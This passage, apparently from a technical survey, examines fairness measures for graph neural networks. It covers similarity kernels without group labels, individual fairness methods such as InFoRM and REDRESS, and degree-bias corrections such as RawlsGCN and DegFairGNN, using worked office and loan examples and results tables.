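| Email-EU, a European research institution | 339 | 7,066 | 8 departments | 0.72 |
| Last.fm, a music site, users in Asia | 2,785 | 17,017 | 9 countries | 0.90 |
| Deezer, a music site, users in Europe | 1,090 | 3,623 | 2 genders | 0.02 |

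The classification tests used the first two. An optimisation program started from a set of yes/no labels and changed as few as possible while keeping the total number of favourable labels the same and bringing every smoothed outcome up to a minimum level. The researchers used this minimum instead of the inequality index because the index is not linear and would not fit into the program. They then raised the minimum until no solution existed.

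The program reduced inequality between the two camps on PolBlogs from 0.85 to 0.04 and changed 32% of the labels. On Email-EU, it reduced inequality between departments from 2.45 to 0.09 and changed 29% of the labels. It did not use the group labels in either case.

The remaining inequality is not negligible. The blogs divide almost evenly between the camps, and for two equal groups a value of 0.04 means that a blog in the favoured camp is about 1.5 times as likely to have a favourable label as a blog in the other. That would fail the 10% tolerance for ratios in Farnadi and colleagues' conference example. On Email-EU, a value of 0.09 means that a department's rate of favourable labels typically differs from the overall one by about 30% of the overall rate.

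The initial labels also made the inequality easy to detect from the network. Liu and colleagues first gave favourable labels only to members of chosen groups, so the inequality was extreme and matched the pattern of ties. Real decisions rarely exclude an entire group, and a smaller gap, such as 60–40, is easier to confuse with the effects of irrelevant ties.

The percentages of changed labels do not measure lost accuracy, because the labels were artificial and the tests had no true outcome, such as whether someone repaid a loan, to check them against. The number of favourable labels stayed the same, so changing 32% of the labels means that 16% of the blogs lost a favourable label and 16% gained one. Every change would have introduced an error if the original labels had been correct, but some changes might have corrected errors if those labels had come from a biased process.

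The effect of the redistribution also depended on position in the network. Afterwards, blogs with few links were more likely than others to have favourable labels, while people with few links in Email-EU were generally less likely to have them.

### Detected communities and the failure on Deezer

A simpler alternative is to divide the network into communities automatically and treat these as the groups. The Louvain algorithm, a common choice, looks for clusters with many ties inside and few between them. Demographic parity or any other group criterion then applies as usual.

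Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by using each to choose whom to tell about a job so that the news spreads fairly. Both methods chose recipients one at a time to raise the lowest average chance of hearing the news. Louvain communities worked poorly on PolBlogs because some were tiny and isolated, so the news was unlikely to reach them and the lowest average chance stayed near zero whomever the method chose. The similarity kernel, which has no hard boundaries, avoided this problem and gave the lowest inequality between political camps for any number of initial recipients.

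Part of that advantage came from the goal, not the kernel. When the researchers gave the Louvain method a goal that counted every community instead of only the worst-off, it did much better on PolBlogs and Last.fm. The kernel still had the lowest inequality on PolBlogs and Email-EU, but on Last.fm it and Louvain were about equal when many people received the news at the start.

The remaining tests concerned recommendations, where the aim was to show each artist about equally often to users in different groups while still recommending music that users like. On Last.fm, the kernel reduced user satisfaction less than a method that equalised exposure across all individuals, but more than a method that knew each user's country. Louvain did as well as the kernel because ties on Last.fm follow national borders so closely that both easily identify the countries.

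On Deezer, both approaches reduced the gap between men and women no better than equalising exposure across individuals did at the same level of user satisfaction. The method that used gender data did far better. Users' ties hardly followed gender (the assortativity was 0.02), so more ties of the same kind would not have helped much. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the sparseness of the network, as Deezer users make few connections, but the users in the test had about seven ties each on average.

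The Deezer result shows the measure's most serious weakness. If ties don't depend on gender, smoothing mixes men and women almost evenly, and group-free inequality can be low no matter how badly a company treats women. An organisation without labels cannot tell whether its own network is more like Last.fm's or Deezer's. To find out, it would have to ask a sample of people for their gender, and it could then use that sample to estimate demographic parity directly. According to sociological research cited in the paper, race and ethnicity are the strongest source of homophily in personal networks, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. The measure is therefore more promising for detecting racial discrimination than sex discrimination.

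### Does a similarity score keep group membership private?

Liu and colleagues say their measure respects privacy reasonably well because it never uses or infers protected attributes. They acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. They also criticise community detection for placing people in groups, which could reveal things they have chosen not to disclose.

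The two methods differ less than they seem to. In the office example, the kernel with d = 1 separates the women from the men and leaves out only the group names. Higher dimensions give graded scores, but whenever the network is homophilous, anyone who knows the sex, party or religion of a few people can use the scores to make a good guess about the rest. As the paper explains, the same coordinates are a standard starting point for dividing a network into communities. The measure works only when similarity reveals group membership, so a kernel that makes the measure work better also reveals more about which group each person belongs to.

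The kernel contains nothing beyond the network it came from, so an organisation that already holds the ties learns nothing new from it. There is real value in never writing "probably gay" or "probably Muslim" next to someone's name, because the label can be wrong, and other people can find it in a file and act on it. But the organisation could still work out these labels, so the benefit comes only from not recording them. It would be safer to calculate the kernel, publish only the final inequality value and delete the rest.

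Information about groups can persist even in data that contain neither labels nor ties. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied gradients, which show how each training example would change a model's weights. In a dataset of German bank customers, the gradients of misclassified people from different demographic groups hardly overlapped, so someone could often infer a person's group from them. In Pokec-z, part of the Slovak social network Pokec, the gradients overlapped completely.

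Other methods keep the labels but restrict who can see them. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) discusses having a trusted third party collect protected attributes. It also discusses combining a company's own records with separate public data to estimate how unfair the company's decisions could be. Neither method requires the company to guess anything about individuals, but third-party data is still hard to access.

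### Later methods without group labels

Most later methods for networks have gone back to guessing the labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, criticise group-free inequality because it isn't guaranteed to uncover the groups of interest. The Deezer result supports this criticism. Their own system infers each person's protected attribute from features and ties, with a penalty that discourages it from using the outcome, such as guessing applicants' race from whether they got a loan. It then trains a GNN that masks the information associated with the inferred attribute.

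On Pokec-z, the difference in favourable decision rates between two regions fell from 7.5 percentage points with an ordinary GNN to 2.8 with the new system, while predictive performance stayed about the same. The best competing method had a gap of 3.2 points, well within the margin of error of the new system's result. On a credit card dataset, where the protected attribute is age, the gap fell from 11.7 points to 3.6, but accuracy also fell, from 78.1% to 75.4%.

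The experiments did not include group-free inequality, so they cannot show that guessing labels works better. The criticism also applies to *fairGNN-WOD*, because an inferred attribute may not match the real one either. Its designers acknowledge that a model could improve its fairness figures just by reassigning people to different groups, a danger shared with discriminative patterns with uncertain membership. Group-free inequality avoids this when the kernel is fixed before anyone adjusts the decisions.

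One compromise is to use the labels of people who volunteer them. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) describes a system that learns from partial labels to guess the missing ones and adjusts each person's influence on training based on how confident its predictions are. The known labels would also let an organisation check how closely network ties follow the attribute. This check is less reliable if the volunteers are atypical, and people who fear discrimination may be the least likely to volunteer.

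Zhu and colleagues avoid guessing group labels. They train a deliberately biased model, then give extra weight to certain examples according to their gradients. In seven artificial networks with increasing bias, the gap between groups' average gradients correlated at 0.93 with the gap in demographic parity. Calculating that correlation required the true labels, so they also propose a measure that needs no labels, the distance between peaks in the distribution of gradients. It has the same problem as the similarity kernel. On Pokec-z, the two groups' gradients coincide, so there are no separate peaks to measure, and without labels nobody can tell whether that is because the model is fair or because the gradients don't reflect the group.

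## Similar outcomes for people who are close in the network

Group-free inequality treats people who are close in a network as likely members of the same group, and it counts a cluster in which everyone succeeds as a warning sign. Individual fairness on graphs, by contrast, requires people who are close to receive similar outcomes. Neither approach needs group labels.

### The general principle

Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their classifier M gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x), such as a 70% chance of a loan, instead of a fixed decision. Someone must also supply a distance d(x, y), which is small when two people are similar for the task in question. The classifier is fair if, for every pair,

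D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes/no decision, D can be the difference between the two chances of a yes. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

A classifier can meet the condition and still make poor decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* points out that giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the most accurate classifier among those that meet the condition.

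### Where similarity comes from

The definition does not specify what makes two people similar. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) calls this the obvious question and mentions a proposal to have a human arbiter answer it. Methods for graphs base similarity on human judgement, recorded features or ties.

With ties, the usual measure of closeness is the Jaccard index, the number of neighbours two people share divided by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them. By this measure, people are close when they have many of the same contacts, even if they don't know each other. In the six-person office, Ada knows Bea and Cleo, while Cleo knows Ada, Bea and Dan. They share one neighbour, Bea, out of four distinct ones, so their similarity is 1/4. Ada and Dan don't know each other, but they share Cleo out of three distinct neighbours, so their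 similarity is 1/3. Cleo and Dan know each other but have no neighbour in common, so their similarity is 0.

To compare two people by their features, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between their lists of values, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The features may include protected attributes or proxies for them.

A similarity measure is purely structural only if it is calculated from ties alone, as the Jaccard index is here. When similarity comes from features or human judgement, an auditor can check the outcomes without knowing who has a tie to whom, so the criterion is not relational, even if the classifier is a graph neural network.

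### The Laplacian measure

Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, adapted the principle to graphs. They write S(i, j) for the similarity of nodes i and j, and Y(i) for the output for node i, which may be one number or several. Their starting point is a limit for each pair:

‖Y(i) − Y(j)‖² ≤ ε / S(i, j)

The constant ε sets the tolerance. More similar pairs have a tighter limit, and pairs with a similarity of 0 have none. Since few models will meet the limit for every pair, Kang and colleagues add up the differences, weighted by similarity:

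Σᵢ Σⱼ S(i, j) · ‖Y(i) − Y(j)‖² = 2 · Tr(YᵀLY)

L is the Laplacian matrix of the similarities. Its diagonal entries are each person's total similarity to everyone else, and its off-diagonal entries are −S(i, j). The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The double sum counts every pair twice, while the bias measure, Tr(YᵀLY), counts each pair once.

Suppose a model gives Ada a 0.9 chance of promotion, Cleo 0.5 and Dan 0.3. With the Jaccard similarities above, the Laplacian for these three is:

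| | Ada | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7/12 | −1/4 | −1/3 |
| Cleo | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Dan | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Multiplying this matrix by the three chances gives 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Multiplying each result by that person's chance and adding the products gives 0.27 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.16. The pairwise calculation gives the same total, 1/4 × 0.4² + 1/3 × 0.6² = 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16.

This total is hard to interpret by itself. It grows with the number of similar pairs, and halving every output divides it by four, even though nobody's relative position changes. A low total can also include one very unequal pair among many equal ones.

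### Early methods: InFoRM and REDRESS

Kang and colleagues reduce the bias in one of three ways: by altering the network, by adding the bias measure as a penalty when fitting the model, or by smoothing the finished outputs. Smoothing needs no access to the model. It looks for new outputs that stay close to the old ones but have less bias, and the solution comes from the linear equations

(I + αL) · Y_new = Y_old,

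where I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the value in their experiments, the chances become about 0.80 for Ada, 0.53 for Cleo and 0.37 for Dan. The average stays the same and the bias falls from 0.16 to 0.08.

Kang and colleagues tested the methods on five networks, including physicists who had written papers together and gamers on the streaming site Twitch. With Jaccard similarity, the penalty reduced bias in PageRank, which ranks nodes by importance, by 48–62%, and smoothing reduced it by 27–37%. After smoothing, 90–98% of the original top 50 nodes stayed in the top 50, so the ranking changed little, but the test doesn't show whether it was correct. The other tests concerned clustering and link prediction, so none of the tests involved classifying people. They also give an upper limit on how much smoothing can change the results, but it is too loose to be useful.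 The change can never exceed the size of the original outputs, and even for their smallest network the limit is more than 60 times that size.

In *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2021) object that the Lipschitz condition compares distances on two unrelated scales, which makes the constant hard to set. A fixed limit also doesn't account for how far each person is from everyone else. Their method, REDRESS, uses rankings instead. For each person, it ranks the others by how similar they are to that person and again by how close their outputs are to that person's output, and the two rankings should match.

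In the office example, Ada is more similar to Dan than to Cleo, but her chance of promotion is closer to Cleo's. Smoothing halves the Laplacian bias but doesn't correct this order. The ranking rule doesn't limit how large the differences are, so swapping Cleo's and Dan's chances would satisfy it for Ada and still leave Dan 40 percentage points behind.

Training a GNN requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model's weights, but a ranking changes in jumps. REDRESS therefore estimates, for each person, the probability that one colleague's output is closer to theirs than another's is, and penalises the model when these probabilities don't match the known similarities. It gives more weight to pairs whose order affects the top of the list, and considers only the ten or so people with the closest outputs.

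Dong and colleagues measured fairness by NDCG@10, which is 100% when the top ten places match the similarity ranking perfectly and gives more weight to the highest places. These are their results for classifying research papers (ACM) and researchers (the other two networks) by field, with Jaccard similarity and a standard GNN:

| | ACM, accuracy | ACM, NDCG@10 | Computer scientists, accuracy | Computer scientists, NDCG@10 | Physicists, accuracy | Physicists, NDCG@10 |
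|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN | 72.5% | 25.4% | 90.6% | 18.3% | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| InFoRM penalty | 69.1% | 12.0% | 87.6% | 19.2% | 94.5% | 1.8% |
| REDRESS | 72.0% | 29.1% | 89.2% | 21.3% | 93.9% | 1.9% |

REDRESS did best on the score it was built to improve, while the InFoRM penalty halved that score on ACM. For the physicists, REDRESS raised the score by a relative 23%, but the lists still hardly matched. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) found the same pattern on seven datasets. InFoRM, REDRESS and a third method, GUIDE, each did best on their own measure of individual fairness, so calling a method "individually fair" means little without naming the measure. The methods also generally lost some predictive performance.

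### Newer methods: SaGIF and FairExpand

The nodes most similar to a given node by ties are often not the most similar by features. In *SaGIF*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) listed each node's ten most similar nodes by ties and again by features, then counted how many nodes appeared on both lists. Most nodes had a low overlap in all three networks they examined. The outputs of ordinary graph neural networks matched the similarity rankings better for nodes with a high overlap.

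Zhu and colleagues conclude that this disagreement is the source of individual unfairness in GNNs. This is plausible because a GNN mixes features along ties, so someone whose contacts have very different features will get an output unlike that of people with features similar to their own. But their evidence is a correlation, and nodes with a high overlap may be easier to classify for other reasons.

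SaGIF combines both kinds of similarity. It links each node to those with the most similar features, averages this new network with the original one, and treats two nodes as similar if they have similar links in the result. It then gives the GNN extra inputs that describe each node's position among its similar nodes. Among five methods tested on six networks, SaGIF had the best average rank on NDCG@10, 1.83 with one type of GNN and 1.33 with another, compared with 2.00 for REDRESS with both types. REDRESS did better on a second ranking score with the first type. Some of SaGIF's gains were tiny. On Cora, a citation network, it raised NDCG@10 from 58.6% to 58.9% with the first type of GNN. On the physicists' network, it did slightly worse than no correction.

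Zhu and colleagues computed these fairness scores by comparing outputs with feature similarity alone, for consistency with earlier studies. The scores therefore do not show whether SaGIF gives more similar outcomes to people who are close in the network, or to people who are similar by its own combined measure.

FairExpand deals with a practical problem. Earlier methods assume that someone knows the similarity of every pair, but a network of 10,000 people has about 50 million pairs, far too many for experts to judge. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, start with a small set of known pairs and repeat two steps:

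1. Train the GNN with the Laplacian penalty on the pairs known or guessed so far.
2. Use the GNN's outputs to guess which other pairs are similar, and add the most probable ones together with some random pairs.

Without the random pairs, the guesses almost never reached people outside the original set. Adding the pairs lowered the bias on the Coauthor network from 5,141 to 2,780, but also lowered F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.82 to 0.78. Some of the reduction in bias may be unrelated to similarity, since penalising differences between random people makes everyone's outputs more alike.

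Salganik and colleagues compared methods by a balance score that gives 70% of the weight to the share of the ordinary GNN's F1 that a method keeps and 30% to the share of bias it removes. They report that FairExpand scored best on five of six networks and second best on the sixth. However, their published averages for F1 and bias don't support this ranking. For Amazon, a network of purchases, they report scores of 0.73 for FairExpand and 0.69 for the InFoRM penalty, but the scores calculated from the averages are 0.88 and 0.90. By this calculation, the InFoRM penalty comes first on three networks and FairExpand on two. FairExpand still removes more bias than the InFoRM penalty on five of the six networks, and its F1 is lower than the penalty's on only two of those five, Coauthor and Amazon.

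In the same experiments, PFR, an older method that ignores the network, reduced the bias on Cora to 0.00, but F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.37. This fits the warning in *Fairness Through Awareness* that giving everyone the same output always satisfies the condition.

Salganik and colleagues simulated the expert judgements by comparing features, so their fairness criterion did not use ties. In *Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information*, Sium, Li and Varshney criticise earlier research for considering only features. The criticism applies to the FairExpand experiments, but it is overstated for InFoRM and REDRESS, whose designers also tested them with Jaccard similarity.

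### When ties follow group lines

Smoothing outcomes along ties can leave a gap between groups untouched, or turn a small gap in scores into a large one in decisions. Suppose two groups of ten people apply for loans. Within each group everyone knows everyone else, and nobody knows anyone in the other group. A model gives creditworthy applicants a score of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, and the bank lends to anyone above 0.5. Six people in group A and four in group B are creditworthy. Any two members of the same group have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and smoothing with α = 1 has this effect:

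| | Score before | Loan before | Score after | Loan after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 6 creditworthy | 0.80 | yes | 0.59 | yes |
| Group A, 4 others | 0.20 | no | 0.52 | yes |
| Group B, 4 creditworthy | 0.80 | yes | 0.48 | no |
| Group B, 6 others | 0.20 | no | 0.41 | no |

Smoothing reduces the Laplacian bias by 99% but leaves the average scores of the two groups at 0.56 and 0.44. The lending gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100, and the bank now lends to four people who will probably default and refuses four who would probably repay.

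The example is extreme. If the groups had some contacts in common, smoothing would also pull their averages together, though slowly if most similarity were within groups. The problem also arises without graphs. According to the abstract of a talk by Dwork, treating similar people similarly, as in *Fairness Through Awareness*, guarantees demographic parity only if the distance meets certain conditions. Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called "fair affirmative action", which imposes parity for a group and then treats similar individuals as similarly as parity allows. This remedy requires group labels, which individual fairness does not otherwise need.

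### Does closeness ever indicate merit?

A supporter of the principle can answer that the example uses the wrong similarity. Dwork and colleagues require a distance that suits the task, which for a loan means the distance should depend on ability to repay. If similarity linked the ten creditworthy applicants only to each other, and likewise the other ten, smoothing would change nothing. The bank would still lend to six people in group A and four in group B, but that gap would reflect creditworthiness, provided the scores were fair.

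The reply supports the principle but doesn't justify using ties to measure similarity. Measuring similarity by merit requires evidence of merit, and anyone who has that evidence doesn't need to count shared contacts. Recorded features aren't a safe substitute for that evidence either. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) observes that a realistic similarity measure often won't be a simple function of the features available to the classifier.

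Closeness is sometimes relevant. Two people who wrote a paper together have a claim to similar credit for it, because the tie records a shared achievement. Papers that cite the same work are probably about the same subject, which is a good reason to classify them alike. Most networks in these experiments are of this kind, with papers or researchers sorted by field, so they provide little evidence about loans or promotions.

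Ties can also predict merit without being part of it. In Okafor's model of referrals, able workers tend to know other able workers. Lenders have started to use social networks for credit scoring. According to Dong and colleagues, this has broadened access to credit but still leads to unfair decisions about some groups, such as people on low incomes. Such a prediction may be accurate on average and still be unfair to an individual. Smoothing lowers Ada's chance of promotion from 0.9 to 0.8 only because Ada shares contacts with lower-scoring colleagues, and an employer would need a better reason to tell Ada the decision was fair.

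A purely structural rule also does not protect people without ties. Their similarity to everyone else is 0, so a bank could refuse them all without increasing the Laplacian bias.

### Spreading outcomes instead of smoothing them

If closeness mainly reflects group membership, fairness requires the opposite of smoothing. In the loan example, smoothing nearly eliminates the Laplacian bias but moves all the loans to one part of the network. This raises group-free inequality, computed with the two groups as the kernel, from 0.04 to 1.

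The survey by Dong and colleagues includes a clustering rule that also spreads people out, even though it is called individual fairness. It requires each person's neighbours to be distributed across the clusters in proportion to cluster size. If one cluster received loans and contained half the population, half of each person's friends should be in it. Smoothing, by contrast, would ideally give all of a person's friends the same result.

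Both kinds of measure can use the same ties. The choice between them depends on whether people who are close in a particular network tend to be equally deserving or just belong to the same group. Finding that out requires information about the people themselves.

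## Equal treatment of well-connected and poorly connected people

Degree fairness groups people by their number of ties and compares the groups, much as demographic parity compares women with men. Unlike individual fairness on graphs, it also covers people without ties.

### Equal accuracy and equal rates

Liu, Nguyen and Fang (2023), in *On Generalized Degree Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, define two versions. For any class y and any two degree groups G and H, they require:

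- Degree equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, G) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, H). The model recognises the members of each class equally often in both groups, so accuracy within each class is the same.
- Degree statistical parity: P(Ŷ = y | G) = P(Ŷ = y | H). Both groups receive each decision at the same rate, whether or not the decisions are correct.

Suppose a firm uses a model to decide promotions for 100 employees with many contacts and 100 with few. Half of each group deserve promotion:

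| | Deserving, promoted | Deserving, passed over | Undeserving, promoted | Undeserving, passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many contacts | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Few contacts | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The firm promotes 50 people in each group, so degree statistical parity holds, but the model classifies 90% of the well-connected employees correctly and only 60% of the others. Conversely, if 60 of the well-connected employees and 40 of the others deserved promotion, a perfect model would be equally accurate for both groups but violate parity by promoting them at different rates.

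Liu and colleagues also generalise degree by counting all r-step routes that start from a person. Ada and Ed, from the six-person office, each have two contacts, but at r = 2 Ada has five routes and Ed has three because Ada's contacts know more people.

### Why models make more mistakes about people with few ties

Graph neural networks average over neighbours, and an average of a few numbers is less reliable than an average of many. Suppose each neighbour of a creditworthy person gives a signal of +1 plus random noise, and each neighbour of anyone else gives −1 plus noise. The model predicts repayment if the average is above 0. If the noise is independent and has variance σ², the average over d neighbours has noise variance σ²/d. With σ² = 4 and normally distributed noise, the results are:

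| Neighbours | Noise variance | Standard deviation | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1% |

The advantage of having more contacts depends heavily on the noise from each contact being independent. Suppose the noise from any two contacts has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all work in the same office. The error rate is then 28% for people with two contacts and 25% for people with twenty, because the extra contacts add little new information.

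Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) give a more general version of this argument in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*. They take the gap between the model's score for the right class and its score for a wrong one, and define R as the squared mean of this gap divided by its variance. The probability of confusing the two classes is then at most 1/(1 + R). In the example with independent noise, R is 0.5 for two neighbours and 5 for twenty, so this probability is at most 67% and 17% respectively. Strictly, the result proves only that high-degree nodes have a lower ceiling on their error rate, although the paper describes it as proof that they tend to have fewer errors.

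They also surveyed 38 papers and found eleven proposed causes of degree bias, some of which contradict each other. They assess eight of them:

| Proposed cause | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Low-degree nodes get too little information, or too noisy | Supported |
| High-degree nodes have more ties to labelled training examples | Supported |
| High-degree nodes have more neighbours of their own class | Supported |
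| Outputs for high-degree nodes are easier to separate by class | Supported |
| High-degree nodes dominate training | Supported, but matters mainly when training is short |
| High-degree nodes gain influence as the model gets more layers | Doubtful, as the bias already appears with three layers |
| The model cannot tell nodes of different degrees apart | Doubtful, as this hardly limits accuracy in training |
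| Outputs for high-degree nodes vary more | Doubtful, as this is not what causes the errors |

If 5% of people are labelled, meaning they have a known outcome, someone with two neighbours has a 10% chance of a tie to at least one labelled person, and someone with twenty has a 64% chance.

The size of the signal depends on the proportion of a person's neighbours who belong to the same class as them. If half belong to the other class, the signals in the example average to 0 however many neighbours the person has. This fits the findings of Subramonian and colleagues, who saw no clear advantage for high-degree nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes.

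Noise is only part of the explanation. Many graph neural networks divide each neighbour's contribution by the square roots of both nodes' degrees instead of taking a plain average, so their outputs grow roughly with the square root of degree. In these models, the outputs for low-degree nodes vary less but are closer to the boundary between classes, so these nodes are still misclassified more often. The limit on how much one training step can change a node's loss also grows with the square root of degree, and is about three times as high for a node with 20 ties as for one with 2. With enough training, though, the models reached the highest training accuracy possible for them.

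The theory covers only simplified models without nonlinear functions, although the tests on eight networks used ordinary models. Those networks consist of research papers, researchers, products and web pages, so the tests show how the errors arise but not how large they would be in decisions about loans or jobs.

### Distance from labelled examples

A person can have many ties and still be far from anyone whose outcome is known. In *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) prove that the guarantee on a model's accuracy for a group weakens as the group's features, averaged over neighbours, become less like those of the training examples. In their experiments, this difference strongly predicted accuracy. Nodes more steps away from the training set also tended to have lower accuracy.

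In the office example, suppose the firm knows only how Ada and Bea performed after promotion. Finn is four steps from both of them, and a two-layer model would classify Finn using data on Finn, Ed and Dan, none of whom it was trained on. Learning Ed's outcome as well could help more than changing the model. Ma and colleagues conclude that an uneven choice of training examples is likely to produce a large gap in accuracy. But decision makers often can't choose their training examples freely. A bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to, so a part of the network that it refused in the past will also lack labels.

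### RawlsGCN

In *RawlsGCN*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trace the bias to how training updates a model's weights. They show that each update adds up contributions from all nodes, each multiplied by the node's row total in the normalised adjacency matrix. These totals tend to rise with degree. For a person with two contacts who don't know each other, the total is 1.15, compared with 0.91 for each contact.

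RawlsGCN rescales the matrix's rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. In the three-person example, the weights for the middle person are then 0.24 on their own data and 0.38 on each contact's. The weights for each contact are 0.62 on their own data and 0.38 on the middle person's. The RawlsGCN-Graph version uses the rescaled matrix throughout the model, while the RawlsGCN-Grad version uses it only to calculate the updates.

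Kang and colleagues measure bias through the model's loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the correct class. They average the loss over all nodes with the same degree, then take the variance of these averages. In each of the first six networks below, the models learned from 20 labelled nodes per class:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary GNN | Accuracy, Graph | Accuracy, Grad | Bias, ordinary GNN | Bias, Graph | Bias, Grad |
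|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, papers | 80.1% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Citeseer, papers | 68.6% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Computer scientists | 93.3% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Physicists | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Amazon computers | 64.8% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Amazon photo products | 79.6% | 88.6% | 83.7% | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
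| Chameleon | 60.1% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Both versions reduced the bias on every network, usually with little loss of accuracy. The large gains in accuracy on the Amazon networks may partly reflect tuning, because Kang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for their own methods but used a standard one for the ordinary GNN. The rescaling may also be more elaborate than necessary, since making only the rows add up to 1 in RawlsGCN-Graph gave a lower bias than the full rescaling on three of the first six networks.

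On Chameleon, accuracy fell by about 10 points with one version and 14 with the other. The method's name refers to Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but a low variance doesn't guarantee that the worst-off benefit, because a model can lower the variance by performing worse for everyone else. REDRESS, the ranking method for individual fairness, had the lowest bias on Chameleon, 0.02, but its accuracy was only 24%. The variance also counts every degree equally, so a single node with 137 ties can matter as much as a thousand nodes with one tie each.

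### DegFairGNN

Liu and colleagues' method, DegFairGNN, divides nodes into two groups at the average degree, which avoids tiny groups. In each layer, it adds a learned correction to the average over a node's neighbours. The correction depends on the features in the node's neighbourhood and on its exact degree, with separate settings for each group. This correction should fill in missing information for low-degree nodes and remove excess information for high-degree ones. A training penalty pushes the two groups' average predictions together, so the method aims at degree statistical parity.

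The tests compare the top and bottom 20% of nodes by degree. The parity gap is the difference in how often the model predicts a class for each group, and the opportunity gap is the difference in how often it recognises true members of the class. Both are averages over all classes, in percentage points. The task was to predict how much traffic Wikipedia pages get or how often other papers cite a paper from EMNLP, a conference on language processing:

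| | Accuracy, ordinary GNN | Accuracy, DegFairGNN | Parity gap, ordinary GNN | Parity gap, DegFairGNN | Opportunity gap, ordinary GNN | Opportunity gap, DegFairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 62.5% | 69.9% | 9.7 | 5.9 | 36.1 | 21.6 |
| Squirrel | 47.9% | 59.2% | 13.4 | 9.5 | 27.0 | 16.4 |
| EMNLP | 78.9% | 79.9% | 44.6 | 12.4 | 34.1 | 8.5 |

The correction also narrowed the gaps when Liu and colleagues added it to two other types of GNN, with one exception on EMNLP. FairGNN, a rival method that treated degree as a protected attribute, reached 86.8% accuracy on EMNLP but had gaps of more than 50 points.

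The opportunity gaps on Chameleon look surprising, since Subramonian and colleagues found no clear degree bias in the same network. The gaps arise partly because the measure ignores their direction, so a class where low-degree nodes do better adds to the total instead of offsetting the others. Chance also contributes, because each group has only about 90 test pages, or 18 per class if the classes are equal in size. Even if a model had a 60% chance of recognising each page in both groups, the average gap would be about 13 points.

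### Newer methods

*Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) changes the pairs of nodes used in contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs to some pairs and different outputs to others. Contrastive methods often pair a node only with an altered copy of itself, which gives a low-degree node too little to learn from. The new method adds suitable partners for these nodes and adjusts how much each pair counts. The adjustable weights helped low-degree nodes more than high-degree nodes.

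In *GraphPatcher*, Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2023) criticise methods that train mainly on low-degree nodes, because the model is then trained on an unrepresentative network and performs worse. Their system does not change the training, but gives low-degree nodes artificial neighbours when the model makes predictions.

A benchmark in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts the accuracy for the bottom 20% of nodes by degree from the accuracy for the top 20%, so a negative result means that poorly connected nodes do better. Methods that use only ties often had large gaps in favour of well-connected nodes. The paper recommends reporting whether a method amplifies, reduces or reverses the gap, which absolute differences like those for DegFairGNN cannot show because they have no sign.

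### Equal group rates, unequal positions

Group criteria can also miss unfairness that involves position. Suppose a firm employs ten men and ten women. Half of each sex have eight contacts each and half have two:

| | Eight contacts, promoted | Two contacts, promoted | Promotion rate | Rate weighted by contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Women | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 50% | 20% |

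Demographic parity holds. Degree statistical parity also holds, because the firm promotes five of the ten people with many contacts and five of the ten with few. But the promoted men have 40 contacts in total and the promoted women have 10. If promoted staff pass on advice and recommendations, men's promotions help four times as many people, and in a firm where people mostly have contacts of their own gender, most of those people will be men.

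Mehrotra, Sachs and Celis (2022), in *Revisiting Group Fairness Metrics*, address this problem by weighting each group's outcomes according to network position. The last column uses the simplest weight, the number of contacts. For each group, it divides the promoted members' total contacts by all members' total contacts, which gives 40/50 for men and 10/50 for women. This calculation requires both the ties and the protected attribute.

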